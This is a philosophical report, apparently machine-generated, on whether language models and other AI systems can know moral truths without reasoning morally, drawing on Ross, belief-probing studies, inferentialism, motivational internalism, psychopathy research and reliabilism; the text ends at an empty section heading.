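# Whether Artificial Systems Can Have Moral Knowledge Without Moral Reasoning

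## What is being asked, and the terms it depends on

Moral epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies whether anyone can know moral truths, and how. Until recently its subjects were human beings. Language models (neural networks trained to predict text) now give moral verdicts that most people accept on a wide range of everyday cases. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these systems reason about morality or only produce text that looks like reasoning. This report asks whether a system that does not reason about morality could still know that an act is wrong, a narrower question that is partly independent of that dispute.

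Anna has promised to meet a friend for coffee at noon. On the way, she comes across a stranger who has fallen off a bicycle and is bleeding badly. If she stops to help, she breaks her promise. Almost everyone thinks that she is allowed to stop and that it would be wrong to walk on.

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, used a case of this kind to argue that two duties apply, one to keep promises and one to relieve distress. Ross called each a prima facie duty, meaning that it would settle what to do if nothing else of moral importance were present. He thought promise-keeping normally comes first, even if keeping the promise and helping someone else would do equal amounts of good. It gives way only when helping would do very great good and the promise is comparatively trivial. So a system that judges all cases like Anna's correctly must vary its verdicts with at least two things, how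 much the promise matters and how badly the stranger is hurt.

### Three systems

An *answer table* is a list of cases with a verdict stored beside each. If someone has written "permissible" beside a line about breaking a minor promise to help an injured stranger, the table returns "permissible" for Anna. If the friend instead needs a lift to hospital and the stranger has only a grazed knee, the table needs a separate line for that case. Without one, it returns nothing or, if the lookup is sloppy, the old verdict, which is now wrong.

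A *verdict classifier* is a neural network that takes a description of a case and outputs a verdict without giving reasons. Its developers trained it on many thousands of descriptions that people had labelled "wrong" or "permissible". It therefore has an output for Anna's case whether or not the training set contained anything similar, and the output may well change to "wrong" for the grazed knee. It might change because the output depends on how serious the injury is, or because the word "hospital" happened to go with blame in the training set, and nobody can tell which from a single verdict.

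A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out considerations before its verdict. In Anna's case, it would write that she gave her word, that the friend stands to lose half an hour, that the stranger could die, and that the danger to the stranger matters far more. It would then answer "permissible". In the case of the grazed knee, it would write different considerations and probably give a different verdict.

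Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the network processes a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical weights to make the actual next token more probable. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Reasoning models usually go through further reinforcement learning, in which the model produces intermediate text before its final answer and good final answers are rewarded.

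Language models take in moral content throughout training, first from the novels, advice columns and philosophy in the pretraining text and later from raters' preferences. Earlier researchers had expected to need something else, such as a hand-coded moral theory or a machine equivalent of human moral learning. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, hold that ordinary training turned out to be enough for at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning.

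We mostly can't tell these systems apart by their test scores. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. All but one test verdicts, 52 compare the model's judgements with some reference standard, and 66 use a fixed set of cases. An answer table containing the cases and the reference verdicts would get full marks for its verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues point out that newer models may have been trained on the published tests, so for those cases a language model might be closer to an answer table than it looks.

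Hence a distinction between *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs however they come about, and *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. (Snoswell and colleagues draw the line a little differently. For them ethical competence comprises an ability to understand moral concepts and reasons and an ability to shape one's behaviour accordingly.)

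### Knowing, reasoning, responding, understanding

*Moral knowledge* is knowing that a moral claim is true, for example that it would be wrong for Anna to walk on. It is distinct from knowing why the claim is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, moral knowledge entails, roughly, a justified true moral belief. So the subject needs a true belief, and something has to connect the belief to the truth so that the subject isn't right by luck. Flipping a coin marked "wrong" on one side and "permissible" on the other gives the correct verdict on Anna half the time, but the coin has no moral knowledge. Most of the disagreement is about what makes this connection, such as good evidence, a reliable process, or an ability to reason.

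Ross thought that people know the general duties about as securely as they know anything, but that a verdict on which duty takes priority in a particular case is only a "considered opinion". If that is right, no human knows that Anna should stop, and a machine's failure to know it would not set it apart from people. Anyone who asks the question about machines has to assume, against Ross, that a careful person can know the verdict at least in easy cases.

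*Moral reasoning* is identifying the considerations in a case, weighing them and drawing a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) puts more stress on the thinker. It defines reasoning as active or explicit thinking in which someone, responsibly guided by an assessment of the reasons, tries to reach a well-supported answer to a well-defined question. Anna, who sees the blood and kneels down, may not be reasoning at all by that definition. People also think tacitly, without explicitly trying to support an answer, and some philosophers hold that a person can decide perfectly well by acting on reasons she perceives by instinct or training.

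Anna does have *reasons-responsiveness*. Someone is reasons-responsive when their judgements or acts depend on the morally relevant features themselves, whether or not they deliberate or can state those features. Anna would have walked on if the cyclist had been unhurt, and facts like this make her responsive.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives a richer account with three components. The subject must be sensitive to moral considerations, picking out the injury as morally relevant. It must recognise the injury as a reason against walking on. And it must have regulative control, so that it can weigh competing reasons and would decide differently if the reasons were different. The second and third components involve a fair amount of what others would call reasoning. A system whose verdicts vary with the severity of the injury would be responsive in the thinner sense,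 but it might not meet Semler's conditions.

*Moral understanding* is grasping why an act is right or wrong. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities it involves, which include following someone else's explanation, giving one in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. To distinguish understanding from responsiveness, Semler gives the example of a person who recognises moral reasons, assigns each a weight and acts accordingly, all by following a rulebook. This person responds to moral reasons but may not know why the rulebook gives them the weights it does.

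### Two senses of "moral reasoning"

People who disagree about whether language models reason morally often turn out to mean different things by it. Zhu and Lazar use a fairly modest sense, which includes four abilities:

1. identifying the morally relevant facts (Anna promised, the stranger is bleeding);
2. turning those facts into moral considerations (the promise counts in favour of going on, the bleeding in favour of stopping);
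3. weighing considerations that conflict, with or without the help of principles;
4. recommending a reasonable act that fits the weighing.

None of the four abilities in the list depends on where a system's standards come from, so a system could have all four even if it took every standard from its training data. Zhu and Lazar compared models with philosophers at writing marking schemes for moral dilemmas. They conclude that current models have the first three abilities, but they are more guarded about the fourth. They also leave open whether the models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons. A system might be able to list and weigh considerations when asked, yet give verdicts that depend on something else.

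Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks for a good deal more. Lu wants to know when an AI system would have an ethics of its own, as opposed to one that its designers imposed, and proposes three conditions. The first is moral reasoning, which for Lu means being able to infer what is right or wrong from a framework that someone else supplies and also being able to derive the principles that one should follow. The second is moral intentionality: the system intends to do what is right, on the strength of principles that it derived. The third is moral reflection, the capacity to examine one's own moral framework and revise it on finding an inconsistency. (A drone that gets better at sparing medics because its training penalised hitting them has not reflected, in Lu's sense. Its reward went up.)

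Lu denies that current language models meet even the first condition. They produce their moral judgements, however satisfying, by predicting the next token, and they cannot work out for themselves which principles to follow.

The appeal to token prediction looks weak on Lu's own terms. Lu stipulates that the three conditions concern what a system can do, not the underlying process. Lu also credits AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, with something like insight into the game, while granting that it picks the move that most raises its calculated chance of winning. If choosing moves this way doesn't count against AlphaGo, predicting the next token shouldn't count against a language model. Lu could argue instead that models never come up with principles beyond those they absorbed in training. That might be true, but it is a claim about what models do when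 given the task, and the training method doesn't establish it.

Applying the condition to moral knowledge also carries some risk, because Lu offers it as part of what it takes to *own* an ethics and doesn't suggest that knowledge requires it. Many people got their principles from parents and teachers, never derived any of them, and still know that Anna should stop.

### The negative argument, and four positions

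The case against moral knowledge in machines, at its simplest, goes like this:

1. A subject has moral knowledge only if it is able to reason morally.
2. This system is not able to reason morally.
3. So this system has no moral knowledge.

The argument is valid. Premise 1 asks only for the ability, and does not require that the subject use it every time. (If it did, Anna, kneeling down without a thought, would not know that she ought to stop.)

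"Reason morally" must mean the same thing in both premises for the argument to be valid. In the modest sense, premise 2 is true of the answer table, plausible for the verdict classifier and doubtful for the reasoning model. In Lu's sense, premise 2 is easier to defend for all three systems, but premise 1 may imply that a large part of humanity lacks moral knowledge. The conclusion doesn't follow from premise 1 in the modest sense and premise 2 in Lu's sense, even if both are plausible.

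Some philosophers would defend premise 2 for any machine that lacks consciousness, because they think deliberation, understanding or moral judgement requires it. Semler discusses several of these views and rejects them, arguing that a system could identify an injury, treat it as a reason and act on it without feeling anything. If Semler is right, whether a machine can reason morally depends on what it can do.

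Most of the disagreement, though, is about premise 1, and there are four positions worth testing.

- On the *minimal view*, moral knowledge needs neither reasoning nor responsiveness. A true belief from a good enough source will do.
- On the *responsiveness view*, it needs responsiveness to moral reasons but no ability to reason.
- On the *divided view*, knowledge needs neither, but understanding needs both.
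- On the *demanding view*, knowledge itself needs both.

The divided view includes the minimal view and adds a claim about understanding. This claim is useful because it would explain why the negative argument is tempting even if it is unsound. People who insist that the answer table has no knowledge may have correctly noticed that it lacks understanding.

The table below shows what each view implies about whether a system could know that it would be wrong for Anna to walk on. It leaves aside whether the system has any beliefs at all, which is a serious problem for at least the answer table.

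| | Answer table | Verdict classifier | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal view | Yes, if its verdicts have a good enough source | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Responsiveness view | No | Only if its verdicts depend on the injury and the promise themselves | Only if its verdicts depend on the injury and the promise themselves |
| Divided view | As on the minimal view, but it does not understand | As on the minimal view, but it does not understand | As on the minimal view; it understands only if it both reasons and responds |
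| Demanding view | No | No, unless unstated weighing inside the network counts as reasoning | Only if it both reasons and responds |

### If there are no moral truths

The question rests on the working assumption that some moral claims are true. Error theorists deny this. They hold that moral claims purport to describe objective moral properties, and are false because there are no such properties. If they are right, it is false that Anna would do wrong by walking on, so neither people nor machines can know that she would. An error theorist could still ask whether a system's verdicts match the ones people accept, and whether they vary with injuries and promises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* uses "expressivists" for those who explain the meaning of moral claims by the non-cognitive states of mind the claims express, which are unlike beliefs. Expressivists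 are a kind of non-cognitivist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, non-cognitivists agree with error theorists that there are no moral facts, but deny that this makes moral statements false, because they think the statements aren't descriptions in any substantial sense. An expressivist will first ask whether the machine has any attitudes to express, and whether these would move it to act. Lu thinks that even a very capable system might have no emotions or desires at all. If expressivism is right, moral knowledge in the sense of justified true belief seems out of place for people as much as for machines. But expressivists can keep using much of the vocabulary of truth and knowledge if they take a deflationary view of truth, an option the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes. On that view, to call it true that walking on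 would be wrong is just to say again that walking on would be wrong. Someone who talks this way can still ask whether a machine's verdicts are reliably true, but the answer will express that person's own moral attitudes as well as state some facts about the machine.

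## Moral beliefs and moral concepts in machines

Most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it. If they are right, a system with no beliefs has no moral knowledge, however good its verdicts are. Believing that an act is wrong also seems to require having the concept of wrongness. Either requirement could rule out moral knowledge in a machine, regardless of how it reaches its verdicts.

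A few philosophers reject the belief requirement. In *Knowledge—By Examples*, Colin Radford (1966) described a man who is sure that he never learned any English history. When pressed, the man gives the right date for the death of Elizabeth I but thinks he is guessing. He did once learn the date but has forgotten that he did. Radford thought that the man knew the date without believing it. Even if Radford was right, his example gives little support to the claim that the answer table has knowledge, because the man has many other beliefs about queens and dates, while the table seems to have no beliefs at all.

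### What would count as a belief

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal state that stands for it and guides what one does. Interpretationists think it is enough that one's behaviour makes good sense if we assume one has the belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the network. They want a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model draws on in producing its output. The state is belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards:

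- *Accuracy*: on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, the state mostly marks truths as true.
- *Coherence*: the marks fit together. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning leaves its mark alone, negating it reverses the mark, and the marks extend sensibly to sentences joined by "and" or "or".
- *Uniformity*: the state can be read in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or people.
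- *Use*: the model's output depends on the state as action depends on belief, so that tampering with the state makes the model do worse in predictable ways.

No single standard is enough. Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a model performs well, but many other properties can coincide with truth on a given test. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined a method that identified true sentences with over 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. Coherence has the same weakness, since the opinions of most Westerners might be about as coherent as the truth.

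With moral beliefs, it is especially hard to tell whether a system's state marks acts as wrong or only as *called* wrong. Accuracy tests need settled answers, and the settled answers in morality are more or less the ones most people accept, so the two kinds of state would agree on nearly every test item. They would differ on cases where the majority is mistaken, but the testers would have no agreed answers for those cases.

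Coherence is easier to check, at least in what models write. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tests five model families on ten pairs of moral cases that differ only in wording. Each family gave both cases in a pair the same verdict for nine or ten of the pairs. That is a very small sample, but *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar result: superficial rewording flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts, no more than the models' ordinary inconsistency. Attempts at persuasion flipped 10 to 12 per cent, which could be gullibility or a reasonable reaction to new information.

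Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs in language models, partly because the models' behaviour was so limited. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found a way to get quite far with it. They suppose that for each case the model has a single degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1, that lies behind all its answers. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they assume

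logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(*z*), with β_j > 0,

where logit(*p*) is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). So a "yes" becomes more likely as *z* rises, and its probability passes one half at some threshold. They estimate *z* from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the others.

Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. The predictions ranked the unseen answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement, so one number seems to be enough.

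None of these domains is moral. Someone could run the same test on "this act is wrong", with prompts that ask for a probability, for advice, and for a decision whether to report the culprit. A good fit would be evidence of a stable state behind the answers, but it wouldn't show that the state is a belief. An expressivist would expect the same fit from an attitude of disapproval, because the strength of the disapproval would predict the answers as well as a degree of belief would.

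There is also a question about whose belief it would be. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which passage came before. If a reasoning model has beliefs, then, some of them may belong to a single run and form while it writes. (In a case as easy as Anna's, all the runs would presumably agree.)

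Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that existing AI systems have no mental states on either the representationalist or the interpretationist account. The interpretationist claim, made in January 2025, may be out of date. Smolin and Wilder found that attributing mental states to models predicts their behavior much better as the models become more capable.

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models know anything, moral or otherwise. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists.

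| | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The remaining respondents were undecided or gave no clear answer. Only 22 per cent of the philosophers denied that non-human entities can know things, so many of them objected specifically to attributing knowledge to language models. About half of the philosophers rejected the definition of knowledge as mere true belief, while about half of the computer scientists accepted it. The survey measured opinion about the models of 2024 and did not cover moral knowledge.

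Under the strictest definition of belief that Fierro and colleagues consider, a model believes a claim only if it also believes everything that follows from it and nothing that conflicts with it. When they questioned Llama 3, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs, so by this definition it did not believe that platypuses are mammals. Many people would fail in the same way. Someone who thinks that lying is always wrong, but also that it was fine to tell her aunt she liked a meal she disliked, still believes that lying is wrong.

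### What a probe can find

Researchers often look for internal states with a *linear probe*. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate model that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. The experimenter runs two sorts of text through the language model, such as moral and neutral sentences, and adjusts the weights until the probe tells them apart. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations must contain information that distinguishes the two sorts.

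The weights define a direction in the space of activations, so one can also ask how similar the directions of two probes are. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine near 0.

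In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six moral probes, one for each category of moral concern in Moral Foundations Theory (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity). Each probe learned from 32 moral sentences and 32 neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic. The average cosine between the six probes' directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral probes built the same way for concepts such as tense, grammaticality and sentiment. The moral directions therefore have something in common that an arbitrary set of concepts lacks, but they are far from being a single direction.

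The three models were small, with 1.5 to 7.3 billion parameters. They came from one family, and none had been instruction-tuned. Reblitz-Richardson ran the non-moral comparison only on the smallest model.

"Moral knowledge" in the title means information that a probe can extract, which is much weaker than belief. These probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones but don't separate wrong acts from permissible ones. A network could represent that a sentence is about betrayal without representing whether the betrayal was justified. The six directions may even share something emotional rather than moral, because moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged and Reblitz-Richardson did not test emotional sentences with no moral content.

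It also doesn't follow that the model uses the information. A botanist can tell a tree's age from the rings in its trunk, but nothing in the tree uses that information. Reblitz-Richardson accepts this point and treats some early attempts to alter the directions as inconclusive because they included no comparison with random directions.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of use in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, a study of 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of five moral foundations, they found a direction by subtracting a model's average activations on other scenarios from its average activations on that foundation's scenarios. They added or subtracted multiples of this direction while the model answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers about that foundation rose and fell almost linearly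 with the intervention. So the output does depend on activity along these directions. But a model that endorses loyalty more strongly after the intervention has changed something like its general priorities, which bear only indirectly on whether a particular act is wrong.

Liga and Yu (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied verdicts themselves, such as whether a model continues "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". The model components that change the answer matter just as much for other normative judgements as for moral ones. The models do represent which standard applies, however. When Liga and Yu removed the direction that carries this information from eight models, the moral verdicts became a few per cent weaker, and in seven of the eight they weakened more than the other verdicts did.

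By the standard of use, these models seem to have working evaluative states. The states may not be specific to morality, but that doesn't obviously count against moral belief, since people may well judge bad manners and murder with much the same faculties. It does leave open whether the models have a concept of moral wrongness or only a concept of breaking a rule.

### The parrot and the thermometer

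A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, and a thermometer gives a different reading at each temperature, but neither seems to have a concept of what it detects. Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), and Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), argued that having a concept requires being able to make inferences with it. A person who reports that a ball is red can conclude that it is coloured and that it is not green, and can take back the report on learning that the light was red. The parrot draws no conclusions from its squawk and recognises nothing as a reason to withdraw it.

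Applied to morality, this gives probably the best argument from knowledge to some capacity for reasoning:

1. Whoever knows that an act is wrong believes that it is wrong.
2. Whoever believes that an act is wrong has the concept of wrongness.
3. Whoever has the concept of wrongness can use it in inference, by treating some facts as reasons to call an act wrong and by drawing conclusions from an act's being wrong.
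4. To be able to do this is to be able, in some measure, to reason morally.
5. So whoever knows that an act is wrong is able, in some measure, to reason morally.

The crux is premise 3, and a change of labels shows its appeal. If someone replaced the verdict classifier's two outputs, "wrong" and "permissible", with "likely to attract complaints" and "unlikely to attract complaints", the network itself would not change, and it would still sort the same descriptions into the same two groups. If the classifier had a concept of wrongness before the change, something about it should have made the old labels correct and the new ones incorrect, but it is hard to find anything in what the classifier does that could. A person who uses the word "wrong", by contrast, takes an act's being wrong as a reason not to do it even when nobody would complain, and she doesn't infer from many complaints that an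 act was wrong.

In *Holism* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a worry about such views. If every inference someone makes with a concept helps determine which concept it is, then hardly any two people share a concept, because hardly any two make exactly the same inferences. If only some inferences count, defenders of these views have to say which. The worry is serious for "wrong" because a utilitarian (who judges acts by the total well-being they produce) and a Kantian disagree about what makes acts wrong, and they could not disagree if they had different concepts. Defenders of premise 3 therefore have to settle for a few minimal inferences, perhaps that wrong acts are not permissible, that wrongness counts against doing an act, and that facts such as someone's being hurt can make an act wrong.

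That thinness limits what the argument can prove. A small child who knows that hitting is wrong because it hurts, and that this is a reason to stop, can make the required inferences. But she can't weigh conflicting duties, which is on Zhu and Lazar's modest list of abilities, and she certainly can't derive the principles she should follow, which Lu's account of moral reasoning requires. Premise 3, like the first premise of the negative argument, also requires only a general ability, so someone who has it might still reach a particular verdict by instinct or learn it from a friend.

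So the argument excludes the answer table and very probably the verdict classifier, which draws no further conclusions from the label "wrong." It doesn't obviously exclude the reasoning model. Given Anna's case, the reasoning model generates the statement that the stranger could die, followed by the conclusion that walking on would be wrong. It can then generate the further conclusion that someone who walked on would owe an apology.

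Brandom would ask for more than this, because he holds that asserting a claim commits the speaker to defending it when challenged, accepting what follows from it, and giving it up if the defence fails. A model that drops its verdict as soon as the user disapproves, without being given a reason, does little to defend it. Many people do the same in social conversation, though, and meeting Brandom's standard seems to be a matter of degree.

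### Borrowing a concept from other people

Another reply to the argument is that thinkers don't need to do all this work themselves. Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, said he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other speakers could tell the trees apart and he used the word as they did. Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the Mental*, imagined a patient who thinks the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh, which is impossible because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Burge held that the patient has a false belief about arthritis, rather than a true belief about some other ailment, because his community uses the word for joint disease.

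Language models got their words from human communities too. Herrmann and Levinstein note that some philosophers have argued on grounds like this that the models can refer to things in the world. Pock, Ye and Moore, in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, go further and argue from a general theory of meaning that language models already grasp morality as a human construction.

The community determines what a word means, though, not whether a particular user of the word has the concept. "Wrong" has its usual meaning in a printed list of sins, but the list has no beliefs. Burge's patient can already do a good deal with the concept of arthritis. He knows that it is a painful disease and that doctors treat it, and he gives up his belief about the thigh when his doctor corrects him. So the appeal to the community softens premise 3 without removing it. It supports attributing the concept of wrongness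 to a language model that makes some odd inferences about wrongness but mostly makes good ones and accepts correction, but not to the answer table, which can neither make inferences nor accept correction.

It is also unclear whether "wrong" works like "elm". Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued in the early 1990s that it doesn't, using a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They imagined a planet much like ours whose inhabitants use "wrong" to guide their choices, but whose use of the word responds to a different property of acts than ours does. If "wrong" worked like "elm", the two populations would be talking about different things, but most people feel that they would be disagreeing. This suggests that a concept counts as the concept of wrongness at least partly because it guides action, which may be a further problem for machines.

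### Concepts without feeling

Semler offers an account of moral concepts that a machine without consciousness could in principle satisfy. To have a concept is, roughly, to be able to use it accurately and appropriately, beyond simple cases. This includes being able to recombine it with other concepts. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Semler adds that having moral concepts requires at least being able to distinguish moral norms from merely conventional ones. Semler does not claim that any existing AI system meets these conditions.

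Semler rejects the objection that nobody can grasp what is wrong with hurting people without knowing what pain is like, because part of the concept of pain is third-personal. This part includes the facts that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. People rely on it when they think about anyone else's pain, and it is enough for them to know what they owe to others. A being that knew all this but had never felt pain would lack some understanding of pain, but it would not need that understanding to know that walking past the injured cyclist is wrong.

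Sentimentalists think that to judge an act wrong is to have an emotion such as anger or guilt, or to think it fitting to have one. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares wrongness to colour. A blind woman with a device that identifies the frequencies of light could draw most of the inferences about colours that sighted people draw. In Rodogno's view, she would still not grasp why some colours are calming, because that depends on what the colours look like. On this view, someone who has never felt a moral emotion would have a similar gap in their understanding of wrongness.

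Semler thinks this standard is too demanding. The blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and even work out why, so it seems absurd to say she has no concept of blue. This reply is convincing about colour, but a sentimentalist need not accept that it extends to wrongness. The blind woman borrows her concept from sighted people who track a real feature of surfaces. If acts are wrong only because certain emotions towards them are fitting, a being with no emotions has to rely on other people's emotions whenever it applies the concept of wrongness. It might have excellent information about wrongness without ever making a moral judgement of its own. Semler's account works best if moral facts don't depend on emotions in this way.

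### Judgements that move nobody

If Anna said, apparently sincerely, that it would be wrong to walk on, but felt no inclination to stop, one might wonder whether she meant it. *Motivational internalism* is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily at least somewhat motivated to do it. If this view is right and nothing motivates machines, then machines make no moral judgements, and so presumably have no moral beliefs or moral knowledge.

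Both steps are open to doubt. Externalists, who reject the necessary connection, point to the *amoralist*, a person who knows that something is wrong and does not care. Many internalists allow for such people by weakening their view. In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (1994) holds only that someone who makes a moral judgment is either motivated to act on it or practically irrational, which also allows for depression and weakness of will. Semler argues that a being without consciousness can have desires, in the sense of states that combine with its beliefs to produce action, including a desire that others be well off. By this standard, a language model that acts on its verdicts may have some moral motivation, and one that calls an act harmful and then does it anyway looks rather like an amoralist. The answer table has no states that could count as desires.

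People with psychopathy feel little guilt or empathy, so if they can tell right from wrong, some moral knowledge seems not to need these feelings. Psychologists test whether they can by using a task designed for children. They describe moral violations, such as hitting someone, and conventional ones, such as wearing pyjamas to school, and ask whether each would still be wrong if there were no rule against it. Most children distinguish the two kinds of violation from an early age.

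James Blair gave a version of the task to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic offenders in British secure hospitals (*A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, 1995). The psychopathic group failed to draw the distinction. Unexpectedly, they treated the conventional violations, like the moral ones, as wrong regardless of the rules. Blair suggested that they may have been trying to convince staff that they had reformed. If so, the result shows little about whether they could tell the two kinds of violation apart.

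In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed this incentive. They told participants in advance that half of the acts were moral violations, meaning that they would be wrong even without any rule or law, and asked them to pick these out. Calling everything wrong would therefore produce errors. They tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy and a comparison group from outside prison. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, though his intelligence and his scores on some of the psychopathy subscales did.

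Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. This is weaker than saying that they can, and the subscale results do not rule out that emotional deficits make some difference. In line with this, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, later pooled the existing studies of psychopathy and moral judgement and found only small associations.

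A sentimentalist can say that the offenders were using "wrong" in R. M. Hare's "inverted commas" sense (*The Language of Morals*, 1952), to mean something like "what people call wrong". One can know what people call wrong without making any moral judgement. The sorting task can't exclude this reading, because both readings of "wrong" lead to the same answers. Psychopathic people also have some emotions, which may have helped them learn the distinction.

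The inverted-commas reading is even more natural for a language model, since it was pretrained to predict what people write. A high score on the same task would also be weaker evidence of a moral concept in a model than it was in the offenders. They had spent their lives giving and hearing reasons for moral claims, so it was reasonable to take their correct answers as a sign of a concept they used elsewhere.

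## Knowledge through reliable judgement

The best argument for moral knowledge without reasons is that a reliable source can connect a belief to the truth as well as good reasons can.

Alvin Goldman (1979) developed this idea in *What Is Justified Belief?*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, Goldman's key claim was that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the mental processes that caused it are. Eyesight in good light mostly produces true beliefs, and wishful thinking doesn't. Someone who sees a tree is justified in believing that it is there, even if she knows nothing about eyes and could not say why anyone should trust them. *Reliabilism* about knowledge follows the same pattern: a true belief is knowledge if a process that tends to produce true beliefs produced it. David Armstrong had already compared knowledge with thermometers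 in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought that a belief one hasn't inferred from anything else is knowledge if it indicates the truth as a reliable thermometer indicates the temperature. (The thermometer itself has no beliefs, so it doesn't know anything on this account either.)

Reliabilism is attractive because it can explain how people still know things after forgetting their reasons for believing them. Suppose a nurse worked out years ago that a certain way of getting consent from patients was wrong. She has since forgotten the arguments but still believes the conclusion. It would be odd to say that she stopped knowing it when she forgot the last argument. A reliabilist can explain that she still knows it because good thinking produced the belief and good memory preserved it.

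### Knowing without being able to say how

The nurse once had reasons. Philosophers' favourite example of someone who never had any is the chicken-sexer, who sorts day-old chicks by sex almost without error but has no idea how he does it. In some versions he thinks he goes by sight but goes by smell. Most people are inclined to say that he knows which chicks are male.

Real chicken-sexers are less mysterious than the philosophers' version. The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* describes how they press the chick and look for a tiny bump at its vent, which usually means a male. The vents vary so much that reading them takes many hours of practice. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar (1987) gave novices simple written instructions about the shapes to look for, and their accuracy on photographs of difficult chicks rose from about 60 to 84 per cent. So people can put at least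 part of the skill into words. But the philosophers' version has some basis in fact. Richard Horsey, a cognitive scientist quoted in Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing*, reports that in many cases the experts say they have no idea how they decide. Still, they learned from teachers who corrected them, so they have excellent evidence that they are good at it, which the imaginary sexer may lack.

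Applied to morality, the argument goes:

1. A true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it and the subject has no evidence against it.
2. A process can reliably produce true moral beliefs in a subject who has no reasons for them.
3. So a subject can know that an act is wrong without having reasons for believing it.

Premise 2 is partly empirical and has some support. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) tests language models on ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios with agreed labels. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B got 91.4 per cent right when asked directly and 88.5 per cent when told to plan its answer and then carry out the plan. This is one model and one set of easy cases, and the model may reason internally whatever the prompt. Still, writing out more steps doesn't always make verdicts more accurate.

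A reliabilist can add that reasoning can't be the source of all moral knowledge. Goldman distinguished processes that start from other beliefs, such as inference, from those that don't, such as perception. Inference is only *conditionally* reliable, meaning it tends to give true conclusions if it starts from true beliefs. Anna can reason that the stranger's life matters more than her friend's half-hour, but only if she already has some true beliefs about what matters. If each of those beliefs needed a further reason, she could never start reasoning.

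### Animal and reflective knowledge

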